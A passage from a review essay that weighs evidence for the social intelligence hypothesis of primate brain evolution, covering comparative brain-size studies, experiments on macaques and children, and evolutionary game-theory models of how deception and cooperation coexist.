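Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found a similar pattern in the published literature. They collected 44 analyses of primate brain size and sorted them by the brain measure used. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all 6 analyses that tested this, but with relative brain size (brain size adjusted for body size) in only 7 of 15. Diet showed roughly the reverse. Leaf-eaters had small brains for their body size in 6 of 7 analyses, while ecological measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in only 1 of 5.

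Shultz and Dunbar think the two camps have been answering different questions. On their account, relative brain size shows whether a species can sustain a larger brain than others of its weight, which depends on its diet. Absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio show how much information it can process, which is what social life demands. They therefore object to always controlling for body size. The usual reason for doing so is that a larger body needs more brain for sensing, movement and basic maintenance, but they reply that this applies much less to the neocortex.

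They have a point, because absolute brain size predicts performance on laboratory tasks better than relative size does. But without a control for body size, anything else that comes with being a large animal can produce a correlation. The synthesis is also limited because many of its 44 analyses use data from the same brains, and because too few papers reported effect sizes, so Shultz and Dunbar had to combine significance levels instead.

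The division between brain measures is not completely reliable either. In Chambers and colleagues' data, the best model of the neocortex included diet, home range, life span and weaning age, but no social measure. In that model, fruit-eating was associated with a smaller neocortex than leaf-eating, the opposite of what the diet hypothesis predicts. Their best model of the whole brain included group size and the variety of foods eaten, but a model with no social measure fitted almost as well.

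In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) criticise the standard correction for ancestry used in most of this work because it implies that brain size adapts at once when a species changes its way of life. A lineage that began eating leaves fairly recently may still have much the same brain size as its fruit-eating ancestors. The researchers instead modelled brain size as moving gradually towards the size that suited each way of life, and estimated the speed of change from the data.

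Grabowski and colleagues' best model for 128 species included diet, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation left over after body size. The model predicts that a lineage's brain would become about three times as large over the full 73 million years of the primate tree if it switched from mostly solitary living, where one male's range covers those of several females, to groups in which several males and females mate with one another. Switching to a diet of leaves within such groups would roughly halve brain size over the same period, although the uncertainty is nearly as large as the effect. The researchers suspect that leaf-eaters lost brain tissue to free up energy for a large gut, which would mean that the link with diet has little to do with the intelligence needed to find fruit.

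Doubling group size lowered the predicted brain size by 2.7%, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. So the study supports a social explanation while giving another reason to distrust group size. Its main weakness is that one of the most important changes in mating system coincides with a single ancient jump in brain size, after the ancestors of monkeys and apes split from those of tarsiers. Anything else that changed around then could have caused the jump.

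In the 2026 paper, Dunbar reanalysed the differences within about 25 pairs of species to try to put the causes in order. The species with the larger brain for its body size tended to live in larger groups (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match) and to eat more fruit (0.42). Brain size also tended to differ when one of the two lived more on the ground, where predators are a greater danger. Dunbar then tested the six possible orders in which group size, brain size and body size could have influenced one another. The only significant order was that larger groups led to larger brains, which led to larger bodies.

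Dunbar's explanation is that predators made larger groups necessary, larger groups required larger brains, and a richer diet supplied the energy for them. On this view, studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain growth rather than what selects for it. The explanation is plausible and would reconcile much of the evidence, but about 25 pairs are few for such a detailed account. A test on living species can show that an order of events fits the data, but not that it happened. Dunbar also found the link with group size using relative brain size, the measure for which the 2022 synthesis had found social effects least consistent.

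### Evidence from fish and cephalopods

Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences that confound comparisons between species. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied a small cichlid that shelters in empty shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie close together, and a fish had about six neighbours within half a metre. At another site 14 kilometres away, they are far apart, and most fish had only a mate. Fish at the crowded site interacted almost seven times as often, but the two populations fed at nearly the same rate. A fish of average weight had a brain about 17% larger at the crowded site. The telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was also larger there relative to the rest of the brain.

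The similar feeding rates make it less likely that extra food explains the difference. However, Ma and colleagues studied only two populations, so any other difference between the sites could be the cause. Fish brains also change readily during life, so growing up in a crowd might enlarge the brain without any evolution. The study's count of social behaviour combined biting, submission and following, so the result cannot show whether competition mattered more than friendlier contact.

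Cephalopods provide evidence against a social explanation for large brains. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have large brains for invertebrates, but most live largely alone, many are cannibals, and they often die after breeding once. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those living on or near the seabed, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than those in open water. The effect of habitat was about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. Species that gather in groups had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, though the estimate was compatible with no difference.

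A social life is therefore not necessary for a large brain. But squid are very different from baboons, so we cannot infer from this what happened in primates. Basava and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis, mostly of mammals and birds, that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition both across and within species.

### An energy budget for the human brain

All of these studies rely on correlations. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead calculated how large a brain would be worth the energy it uses. In their model, a growing individual divides its energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its energy to acquire skills, which the individual uses to obtain more energy. The individual can face four kinds of challenge: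 alone against nature, with partners against nature, alone against another individual, and with partners against another group. González-Forero and Gardner based the brain's energy use on measurements and looked for the mixture of challenges that would produce adult brains and bodies of human size.

The model produced human-sized brains when individuals faced a mixture of 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which accounts for most of the deception in the primate records, seemed unimportant. The percentages describe the challenges individuals faced, not how much each contributed to brain size. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of acquiring their own.

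González-Forero and Gardner's model is one of the few attempts to separate competition from the rest of social life, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Skill helps only by bringing in energy, so the model does not directly represent the benefits of outwitting a rival to win a mate or keeping an ally who is useful years later. Ecological challenges produce a human-sized brain only if extra skill keeps adding substantially to energy intake as it accumulates, which González-Forero and Gardner thought culture might explain. They also chose the mixture of challenges because it matched modern humans, so the model is much less informative about why monkeys have larger brains than other mammals.

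### Whether competition did the work

Dunbar and Shultz objected to the narrow reading, arguing that no animal would choose to live in a close-knit group merely to be exploited. The drawbacks of group living strengthen this objection. Members of larger groups compete more for food and have to spend more time foraging, travelling and grooming. Social stress also disrupts females' reproductive cycles and lowers their fertility. Animals should accept these drawbacks only in return for a large benefit, which for Dunbar and Shultz is mainly protection from predators.

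This is a good argument against using competition to explain why primates live in groups, but it works less well against the claim that competition enlarged their brains. Predators may have forced primates together, and competition inside the group could then have favoured cleverer animals. Humphrey's ratchet only requires that the animals stay in the group, for whatever reason. But a defender of the narrow reading would still have to explain why competition did not have the same effect in herds of hoofed animals.

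Comparisons of brain size across species have not isolated the effect of competition either. Byrne and Corp linked neocortex size to deception, but Shultz and Dunbar found that deception tends to occur alongside many other abilities. They recorded whether each of 11 behaviours was present in 129 primate species. Deception clustered with forming coalitions, policing other animals' conflicts, learning from others, innovating, using tools and extracting hidden food. If large-brained species tend to have all of these behaviours, deception explains their brain size no better than coalitions or tool use do.

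A more direct approach is to compare species that differ mainly in how fiercely they compete. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) tested 60 rhesus macaques in Puerto Rico and 40 Barbary macaques in an English wildlife park. The two species are closely related, have brains of similar size and live in similar kinds of group, but rhesus macaques have a steep rank order and fight more severely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more coalitions. The rhesus macaques should therefore do better on tests of social intelligence if competition drives it, and the Barbary macaques should do better if cooperation does.

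The researchers tested whether each monkey followed a person's gaze upwards. They also showed it a person watching a piece of fruit roll into one of two boxes and then reaching into either that box or the empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should look longer when the person reaches into the empty box. A third test used the same method to test whether monkeys expected a person to keep reaching for the same object after it had moved. Both species did about equally well on each test. When Schwob and colleagues combined the tests, individual Barbary macaques were more likely than monkeys of the other species to do well overall.

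This counts somewhat against the narrow reading, since the more competitive species had no advantage. But the evidence is limited because two species provide only one comparison, all the monkeys were male, and both species might have inherited these skills from a common ancestor. Rank and rivalry also matter to Barbary macaques, so the study only compared more competition with less.

Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested the narrow reading against the cultural intelligence hypothesis in an experiment with 280 children aged three to seven in Vancouver. One player divided four stickers between two baskets. The second player chose a basket to keep, and the first got the other basket. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then replaced the adult who had divided the stickers and played four rounds against the other adult.

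In the "selfish" condition, the adult put three stickers in one basket and one in the other, and the opponent always took the three. A child could outwit this opponent by dividing the stickers evenly, which would leave the child with two instead of one. In the "nice" condition, the adult divided them the same way but the opponent always took the single sticker, so the child would get more from an uneven split. A child who copied the adult would divide the stickers unevenly in both conditions.

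In the first round, 28% of children in each condition, selfish and nice, split the stickers evenly. The opponent's behaviour apparently made no difference, though it should have mattered most to a strategist. The adult's example had a large effect. When the adult had split the stickers evenly, 91% of children did the same, compared with 62% of those who could not see how the adults divided them. Playing more rounds changed the children's choices only slightly, even when they were losing stickers by copying. Older children were more likely than younger ones to copy an uneven split.

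Baimel and colleagues also measured how well the children understood other people's thoughts. Children who were better at this did not win noticeably more stickers, but they copied fewer of the adult's pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice. The cultural hypothesis predicts this if people evolved to understand other people's minds in order to learn from them.

The result is good evidence that young children copy others before they scheme, at least in an unfamiliar game, but it is weaker evidence about how the human brain evolved. The adults' rounds served as instructions, so some children may have thought that an uneven split was part of the game. Strategic skill could also have been important in human evolution even if it develops after the age of seven. Baimel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested only the narrow reading.

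### How much support each reading has

The evidence moderately supports the broad reading, that social life helped to enlarge primate brains. Studies with different weaknesses have linked social life to primate brain size, especially to the size of the neocortex, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong. There is also a good case that diet mattered, at least by limiting how large a brain a species could sustain. The estimates still change too much with the data for anyone to say which influence was larger.

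The narrow reading, that social competition in particular explains large primate brains, has weak support. Its best comparative evidence is an uncertain correlation between neocortex size and deception. Studies that try to separate the effect of competition from that of the rest of social life have mostly found little sign of it, but they are too few and indirect to refute the idea. A better test would compare many species by how often group members actually exploit one another, but nobody has collected those figures. Simulations can show that competition between individuals could produce runaway intelligence, but not that it did so in primates.

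## How competition between clever individuals can escalate

Many practical problems have a best solution, and an animal that has found it, such as a chimpanzee that can already crack every nut it picks up, gains nothing from being cleverer. Humphrey compared such problems to the O-level, an exam British pupils used to take at about sixteen, because even Einstein could not have scored more than 100% on it. Contests with other animals have no maximum score, because the skill needed to win depends on how skilled the rivals are. If every male in a group gets better at outwitting the others, each wins about as often as before, and a male slightly better than the rest still has an advantage.

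Biologists call a similar idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes species that must keep evolving to survive against evolving enemies, although on average their fitness does not change.

As chimpanzees become cleverer, their rivals become harder to beat, but nuts do not become harder to crack. Some practical problems can also grow harder, since prey can evolve and culture can keep giving people more to learn.

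### What an arms race needs

In an arms race, the side under stronger selection may evolve faster. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, call this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit runs for its life but the fox only for its dinner. Weak selection for scepticism may help explain why the golden snub-nosed monkeys showed so little defence against false alarms.

An arms race in intelligence can occur only if animals differ in intelligence for partly genetic reasons, since otherwise selection could not increase it. Being cleverer than one's rivals must also lead to more descendants, and this benefit must outweigh the disadvantages of the extra brain tissue.

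Deception and defence can escalate without anyone becoming more intelligent. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* describes a simulation in which new forms of manipulation arise by mutation, and a mutation that suppresses each one follows 400 generations later. Each defence works against only one trick. Humphrey's ratchet also requires that the same general ability help an animal both to invent tricks and to see through them.

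### A model of contests for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates this escalation. Each animal in a population of 50 to 150 inherits two traits. Learning ability determines how easily it picks up a new strategy, and cerebral capacity determines how many strategies its brain can hold. Both traits start at zero, and increasing either one makes the brain larger, which lowers the animal's chance of surviving to adulthood. In the model, an animal with the maximum of both traits has a 78% chance of surviving, compared with 100% for an animal with neither.

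Males occasionally invent strategies, copy them from one another and sometimes forget them. Each strategy has a value in contests and a level of complexity, and the more valuable ones tend to be more complex. A male learns a strategy faster if he has more learning ability, the strategy is simple and many copies of it are in circulation. He almost stops learning once his brain is full.

The males then compete for mates. A male's strength, *m*, is the total value of the strategies he knows, and the probability that male *i* beats male *j* is:

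*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)))

A male's chance of winning a contest depends only on the difference between his strength and his rival's. A male with a strength of 3 beats a male with a strength of 1 in 73% of contests, and so does a male with 23 against one with 21. Both males in the second pair are far more skilled, but neither is more likely to win than his counterpart in the first.

Males that win more contests father more offspring. In the standard version of the model, a male that wins every contest fathers ten times as many as a male that wins half. A male that knows one more strategy of average value than all his rivals wins about 56% of his contests, and so fathers nearly 50% more offspring than a male that wins half. This gain is large compared with the biological burden of a brain, which is one reason competition in the population escalates.

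Both traits stayed close to zero for between 5,000 and 25,000 generations before the escalation began. Gavrilets and Vose call this the dormant phase. Learning ability and the capacity to store what is learned are useless without each other, so a mutation that increases only one of them lowers fitness. Both have to appear by chance and last long enough for the males that have them to learn something from another male. The wait was shorter in larger populations and when more genes affected each trait, because useful combinations of mutations then arose more often.

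Once some males could learn, more strategies stayed in circulation, which increased the benefit of having a brain that could learn them. In this explosive phase, learning ability and capacity both reached substantial levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations, though capacity usually grew faster and further.

In the final, saturated phase, the disadvantages of large brains stopped learning ability from rising further. In one set of runs, learning ability settled at about a third of its maximum. Capacity rose to between 74% and 89% of the highest value that Gavrilets and Vose allowed, depending on how many mates the most successful males could win. The simulations therefore don't show clearly where capacity would have stopped without that limit.

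Strategies became simpler during the explosion, although complex ones gave males a bigger advantage in contests. Males could copy a simple strategy quickly, so it spread through the group within a few lifetimes, while genes for better learning took thousands of generations to spread. The population ended up with large brains that held many simple strategies. In this model the ratchet mostly favoured animals that could remember more, whereas Humphrey had expected it to favour animals that could plan several moves ahead, as in chess.

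The model shows that competition can produce runaway intelligence, but Gavrilets and Vose assumed much of what the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis has to explain. They gave every strategy a positive value in contests and gave the males no opportunity to cooperate. A strategy is only a pair of numbers, so it could represent a deception, a threat or an attractive song. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* notes that the model could equally be viewed as a model of culture. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues more broadly that any mentally demanding skill could drive the process if animals learn it from one another and it helps them reproduce.

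The timescale also seems too short for human evolution. At 23 years per generation, the explosive phase would last between 115,000 and 230,000 years. Gavrilets and Vose thought this was about right for our species, but *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes brains tripling in size over about 4 million years. If social competition drove that growth, something slowed it considerably. Gavrilets and Vose warned against applying the model directly to human history, and said they aimed to test whether the hypothesis was plausible.

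### Adding cooperation

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated individuals that played repeated games against one another. They let natural selection determine whether larger brains were worth having, rather than assuming that intelligence was useful. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, which is named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each driver would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The table shows what a player gets in each round.

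| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

If players meet only once, cooperation disappears from the prisoner's dilemma, as it did in the grooming example. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of their partner. If a share *x* of players cooperate, cooperators average 2 + 3*x* and defectors average 1 + 7*x*. The two averages are equal when *x* is 1/4, so some cooperation survives even without repeated meetings. McNally and colleagues reported a level of 23% in their simulations.

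Each individual's brain was a small artificial neural network, a set of connected units that turn inputs into a decision. The inputs were the individual's and its partner's payoffs in the previous round, and the output was the probability that the individual would cooperate in the next round. The network could have up to ten units for computation and up to ten for memory between the inputs and the output. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these units. An individual with none always cooperated or always defected.

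Every generation, each of the 50 individuals in a population played all the others. Its fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty of 0.01 for every unit in its brain. Individuals with higher fitness had more offspring, and mutations could add or remove units or change the connections between them. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

Conditional cooperation evolved in many forms. Some networks defected only after a partner had defected twice, and others cooperated until they had seen several defections and then never cooperated again. There were also false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then defected.

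In both games, intelligence was most useful while cooperation was rising above the level expected from single meetings. A clever individual has nobody to cooperate with when almost everyone defects, and when almost everyone cooperates, an individual that always cooperates does just as well without having to maintain a larger brain. Between these extremes, individuals benefit from knowing whom to cooperate with, and those with larger brains can use a partner's past behaviour to decide.

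Greater intelligence did not make populations more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with higher average intelligence cooperated somewhat less, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was 0.009, which is too small to matter and is statistically significant only because there were so many generations to analyse.

Intelligence made the level of cooperation vary more in both games. Conditional cooperators could raise cooperation to high levels, but this allowed simpler individuals that always cooperated to spread. These unconditional cooperators were easy to exploit, so defectors or less generous conditional strategies then invaded and cooperation fell again. Conditional cooperation among the grooming monkeys had the same weakness.

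McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger when conditional cooperators were more common, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was true only when at least half of all acts were cooperative, but the correlation then reached 0.55 for strategies that copied the partner's last move. When cooperation was rarer, the initial selection for intelligence came from strategies that cooperated only occasionally. They concluded that complex strategies created a need for other complex strategies that could outwit them.

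These results make the arms race more convincing than in Gavrilets and Vose's model, because intelligence proved useful even though the researchers didn't build that in. They show that selection for intelligence became stronger at certain times, but they don't show that brains kept growing. The penalty for intelligence was also small, since even the largest possible brain reduced fitness by only 0.2, while a single round could yield as much as 8.

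The simulation supports the broad reading of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis better than the narrow one. Selection for intelligence depended on cooperation that individuals could benefit from, and a larger brain helped to solve other problems besides cheating. The false cooperators show that deception can evolve in such a population, but not how common it will be once others can detect it.

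### Intelligence without deceit

Intelligence can also evolve because it makes cooperation more productive. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (dos Santos and West, 2018) models animals that live in groups and can contribute to a benefit that everyone shares equally, such as meat from a hunt. They can also give up some fitness to develop better cognition, which makes their contributions more valuable. Clever animals may gain still more by working together, for example if hunters coordinate their movements.

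Suppose that a group has 15 members and that an animal loses 0.1 by contributing and produces a benefit of 0.6. Each member, including the contributor, then receives 0.04, so a contributor among strangers loses more than it gains. Contributing can still evolve among relatives, because they share many of the contributor's genes. If the members are as closely related as half-siblings, biologists count a quarter of the benefit to each of the other 14. The contribution is then worth 0.04 + 14 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.18, which is more than the 0.1 the contributor loses.

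Now suppose that better cognition lowers an animal's fitness by 0.05 but raises the value of its contribution from 0.6 to 3.1. Once everyone contributes, each clever contributor gets back about 0.21 from its own contribution, so it benefits from cooperating even if the group's members are no longer related. It also benefits from better cognition, which adds about 0.17 to its own share. The intelligence that cooperation made beneficial now keeps cooperation stable. Dos Santos and West suggest that this could explain how early humans kept cooperating as their groups grew and included fewer relatives.

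This route to intelligence needs no deception or cheater detection, because contributing becomes the best choice for a selfish animal and the temptation to cheat disappears. That limits what the model can explain, since many forms of cooperation remain tempting to exploit however clever the partners are. The model also does not produce an arms race, because an animal benefits when its companions become cleverer, and the process stops once everyone has the better cognition.

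Dos Santos and West then added exploitation by letting clever animals take more than a fair share, which made it much easier for intelligence to evolve. With the figures above and no relatives in the group, cognition that only improves contributions can spread once 30% of the animals are contributing. If it also doubles an animal's share when nobody else is clever, 7% is enough. Fully developed cognition can be stable even when it produces nothing for the group. Every animal then bears the burden of a larger brain because any animal with less cognition gets exploited.

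Exploitation therefore strengthens selection for intelligence, but it still depends on cooperation to produce something to take. Close kinship can limit exploitation, because an animal that exploits its relatives harms copies of its own genes.

Competition between groups can also favour cooperative skill. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) modelled abilities that help animals work together. He found that these abilities were more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, and that animals could later use and improve them in dealing with nature. Dos Santos and West point out that cooperation in his model might not last if such conflicts became less frequent.

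### When escalation stops

All of these models include a fitness penalty for intelligence, but other factors can also stop escalation. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, left this penalty out and studied how deeply players reason about one another. A level-0 player only estimates how often its opponent makes each choice. A level-1 player assumes it faces a level-0 player and works out what that player expects. A level-2 player allows for opponents at either of those levels, and the pattern continues up to level 4.

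In a game of hide and seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the lower levels of reasoning died out in order until only level 4 remained. This is the escalation that Humphrey described, and it ended only because Devaine and colleagues had not included a level 5. But the more sophisticated player won less as the gap between the two players' levels widened, because it had more possibilities to consider and predicted simple opponents less accurately.

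In a game where both players gain by making the same choice, although each prefers a different one, the population instead settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. A player is not harmed when a cleverer partner predicts its behaviour in this game, because the partner uses the prediction to coordinate. When Devaine and colleagues mixed the two games, most of the population stayed at level 2 or below if enough meetings were cooperative. In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues also found that limited reasoning could flourish under natural selection, in a game where players take turns and can make reasoning mistakes.

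However, players in Devaine and colleagues' cooperative game have no temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players always defected, however deeply they reasoned. The study therefore shows that common interests can remove the advantage of deeper reasoning, but not that conditional cooperation would do the same.

Humphrey expected that a lack of time would stop the ratchet, and Dawkins and Krebs list other ways an arms race can end. One side may die out, one side may reach its best possible state and keep the other from reaching its own, or both may reach a state that suits them, as flowers and bees have. Some races cycle without ever settling, much as cooperation did in McNally and colleagues' simulations.

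Escalation is most likely when success depends on outdoing others and additional skill keeps helping without serious drawbacks. It slows or stops when the drawbacks of greater intelligence become too large, when a simple rule works just as well, or when animals benefit from having clever partners. Both kinds of situation occur in primate groups, where the same two males may compete for a female and support each other in a fight. The models do not show how often each occurred during primate evolution. They also do not show that deception must be the skill that escalates, because fighting ability, persuasion or a better choice of allies could provide the same relative advantage.

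## How much deception a cooperating population can carry

In the simulations by McNally, Brown and Jackson, some players cooperated at first and then cheated. The simulations did not show what limits the number of such players, because every individual had its own small neural network and strategies kept changing. A year later, McNally and Jackson studied this limit with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

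### Cooperators, open defectors and deceivers

In the model, members of a very large population meet at random and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An individual that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*. Besides conditional cooperators, the population can contain two kinds of cheat. Open defectors never cooperate and don't hide it. Deceivers also never cooperate, but they conceal it, for example by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about their past actions. Concealment reduces their payoff by *d* in every round.

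Conditional cooperators make mistakes, so they help open defectors in a proportion *s* of their meetings. Deceivers get more help than that. With probability *q* the cooperator misses the deception and helps. Otherwise it notices, but still makes its ordinary mistake a proportion *s* of the time. A deceiver that meets a conditional cooperator therefore gets help with probability

*h* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* = *q* + *s* − *qs*

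If *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

- conditional cooperator: (*b* − *c*)*x* − *chy* − *csz*
- deceiver: *bhx* − *d*
- open defector: *bsx*

A conditional cooperator gains *b* − *c* from each meeting with its own kind and loses *c* whenever it mistakenly helps a deceiver or an open defector. Those two types benefit only from meeting conditional cooperators. Deceivers get help more often than open defectors do, but concealment lowers their payoff in every meeting.

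McNally and Jackson assume that *d* is less than *c*, since hiding a defection would have little point if it cost as much as cooperating. They also assume that *b* − *c* is greater than *sb*, so that open defectors cannot invade a population of conditional cooperators. Their illustrations use *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. With these values and no deceivers, conditional cooperators do better than open defectors once they make up more than 12.5% of the population. Below that share, cooperation dies out. The threshold is higher than the 6% in the grooming example because these cooperators make more mistakes.

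### How deceivers can destroy cooperation and then vanish

Suppose first that *q* is fixed, so conditional cooperators are equally good at spotting deception however common it is. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, each gets *b* − *c*, while a rare deceiver gets *bh* − *d*. Deceivers therefore invade when

*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

Another way to write this is *c* − *d* > *b*(1 − *h*). A deceiver saves *c* by not cooperating and spends *d* on concealment. It invades if its net saving is larger than the benefits it misses when cooperators detect it.

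With the values above, conditional cooperators get 1.0 each. If deception goes unnoticed 80% of the time, *h* is 0.84 and a rare deceiver gets 1.26 − *d*, so deceivers invade whenever *d* is below 0.26. If deception goes unnoticed only half the time, *h* is 0.6 and a rare deceiver gets at most 0.9, so deceivers cannot invade even if concealment does not reduce their payoff.

Deceivers that can invade keep spreading until no cooperators remain. A conditional cooperator surrounded by deceivers loses *ch* per round by helping them, while a deceiver loses only *d*, which is always smaller when deceivers can invade. Once the cooperators are gone, deceivers have nobody to exploit but still lose *d* per round to concealment, while open defectors get 0. Open defectors therefore replace the deceivers and remain, because neither a rare cooperator nor a rare deceiver can do better than 0. Someone who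 saw only this final population would find no deception and might never suspect that deception had ended cooperation.

So when detection does not improve, deceivers never last. They either fail to invade or bring about a collapse in which they disappear too.

Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, found a similar split in a simulation where honesty itself evolves. Players on a grid copy what each neighbour reports as its last move, and each inherits a probability of reporting truthfully. Populations that began with an even mix of cooperators and defectors ended as truthful cooperators if this probability started at 0.75, and as lying defectors if it started at 0.65. No mixture of the two lasted, probably mainly because players always believe the reports they get, however often their neighbours lie.

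### Detection that improves as deceivers spread

Real animals might learn from being deceived. McNally and Jackson represent this with the simplest rule, *q* = 1 − *y*, so deception almost always works when deceivers are very rare, and its success rate falls toward zero as they spread through the whole population. This makes deception negatively frequency-dependent, like the capuchins' false alarms.

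A rare deceiver in a population of conditional cooperators now gets *b* − *d*. That is always more than *b* − *c*, because *d* is less than *c*, so some deceivers can always get in. At the other extreme, a rare conditional cooperator among deceivers recognises nearly all of them and helps only by ordinary mistake. It gets −*cs*, while the deceivers get −*d*. The cooperator can therefore invade when *d* > *cs*, or 0.1 in the example. (The published article prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the payoffs leave no doubt about its direction.)

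If each type can invade the other, the population settles somewhere between them. With no open defectors present, setting the payoffs of cooperators and deceivers equal gives

(1 − *s*)[(*b* − *c*)*x*² − (*b* − 2*c*)*x*] + *cs* = *d*

With the example's values, this becomes 0.8*x*² − 0.4*x* + 0.1 = *d*. At *d* = 0.15 the solution is *x* = 0.604, and both types get 0.468. The table shows the outcome for other values of *d* when deceivers enter a population of conditional cooperators.

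| Cost of concealment (*d*) | Conditional cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0 (everyone defects openly) |
| 0.06 | 36% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 60% | 40% | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 81% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.40 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

When *d* is below 0.05, the equation has no solution, because deceivers do better than cooperators in every mixture of the two. Deceivers take over, and open defectors then replace them. When *d* is between 0.05 and 0.1, a mixture is stable, but cooperators cannot re-establish themselves from very small numbers. At *d* = 0.06, for example, they die out if an accident reduces them to less than about 14% of a population that is otherwise all deceivers.

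A mixture must also keep out open defectors, which avoid the burden of concealment. It does so if *b*(1 − *s*)*x*² is greater than *d*, meaning that the benefit of the extra help deceivers obtain outweighs the burden of concealment. At *d* = 0.15 the left side is 0.44, so open defectors cannot invade. McNally and Jackson point out that if deceivers grow too common, too few cooperators remain to make concealment worthwhile, and open defectors can invade.

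Nobody benefits from the deception in the end. At *d* = 0.15 a deceiver gets 0.47, the same as a cooperator and less than half of what everyone would get in a population without deceivers. Concealment lowers the average payoff by only 0.06. The other 0.47 of the loss is help withheld, either by deceivers, who never cooperate, or by cooperators who have become suspicious.

### How much depends on detection

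These percentages depend strongly on how well cooperators detect cheating. If detection improves only half as fast, so that *q* = 1 − *y*/2, a population of only deceivers still fools a cooperator half the time. The share of conditional cooperators then falls from 81% to 50% at *d* = 0.3, and from 60% to zero at *d* = 0.15.

Mistakes about open defectors also matter. If *s* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, with the original rule for *q*, a third of the population can keep cooperating even when deceivers lose almost nothing by concealing their defection. If *s* is 0.3, a mixture survives only when *d* is above about 0.11. When a population readily helps open defectors, deceivers gain little by hiding, and open defection becomes the better strategy. McNally and Jackson also found that deceivers become more common when cooperators give up more relative to the benefit cooperation gives.

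The model shows convincingly that deception and cooperation can coexist if deception becomes less effective as it spreads. It is much less informative about how common deception will be in any real species, because nobody has measured *q*, *s* or *d*. Even the assumption that detection improves lacks good support in some cases, such as the golden snub-nosed monkeys, which showed no clear defence against false alarms. The cooperators in the model also get better at detecting deception without giving anything up. If vigilance took time or brain tissue, they would do worse than the table indicates.

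*The evolution of deception* (2021) reports simulations in which detection does not appear so easily. Individuals choose whether to contribute to a common fund, and others can punish those who do not. Cooperators made up 99% of the population in the long run when nobody could deceive, but only about 19% when deception was possible. A form of interrogation involving peers raised this to 77% when individuals also had a strong tendency to copy successful strategies, but only to 28% when that tendency was weaker.

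### When a higher cost helps deceivers

In McNally and Jackson's mixture, the number of deceivers always falls as concealment reduces their payoff more. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, found that this need not hold if individuals interact only with their neighbours. They placed the same three types on a grid, where each individual played against its four neighbours and strategies spread mainly from successful individuals to less successful neighbours. Conditional cooperators recognised open defectors with a fixed probability but never recognised deceivers.

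When cooperators always recognised open defectors and the cost of deception was low, the three types replaced one another in a cycle across the grid. Deceivers spread into areas of cooperators, open defectors into areas of deceivers, and cooperators into areas of open defectors. Over part of the range, raising the cost of deception made deceivers more common because open defectors, their main rivals, declined. A higher cost reduced the number of deceivers only after open defectors had died out. At a cost of about 0.4, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1, only cooperators remained.

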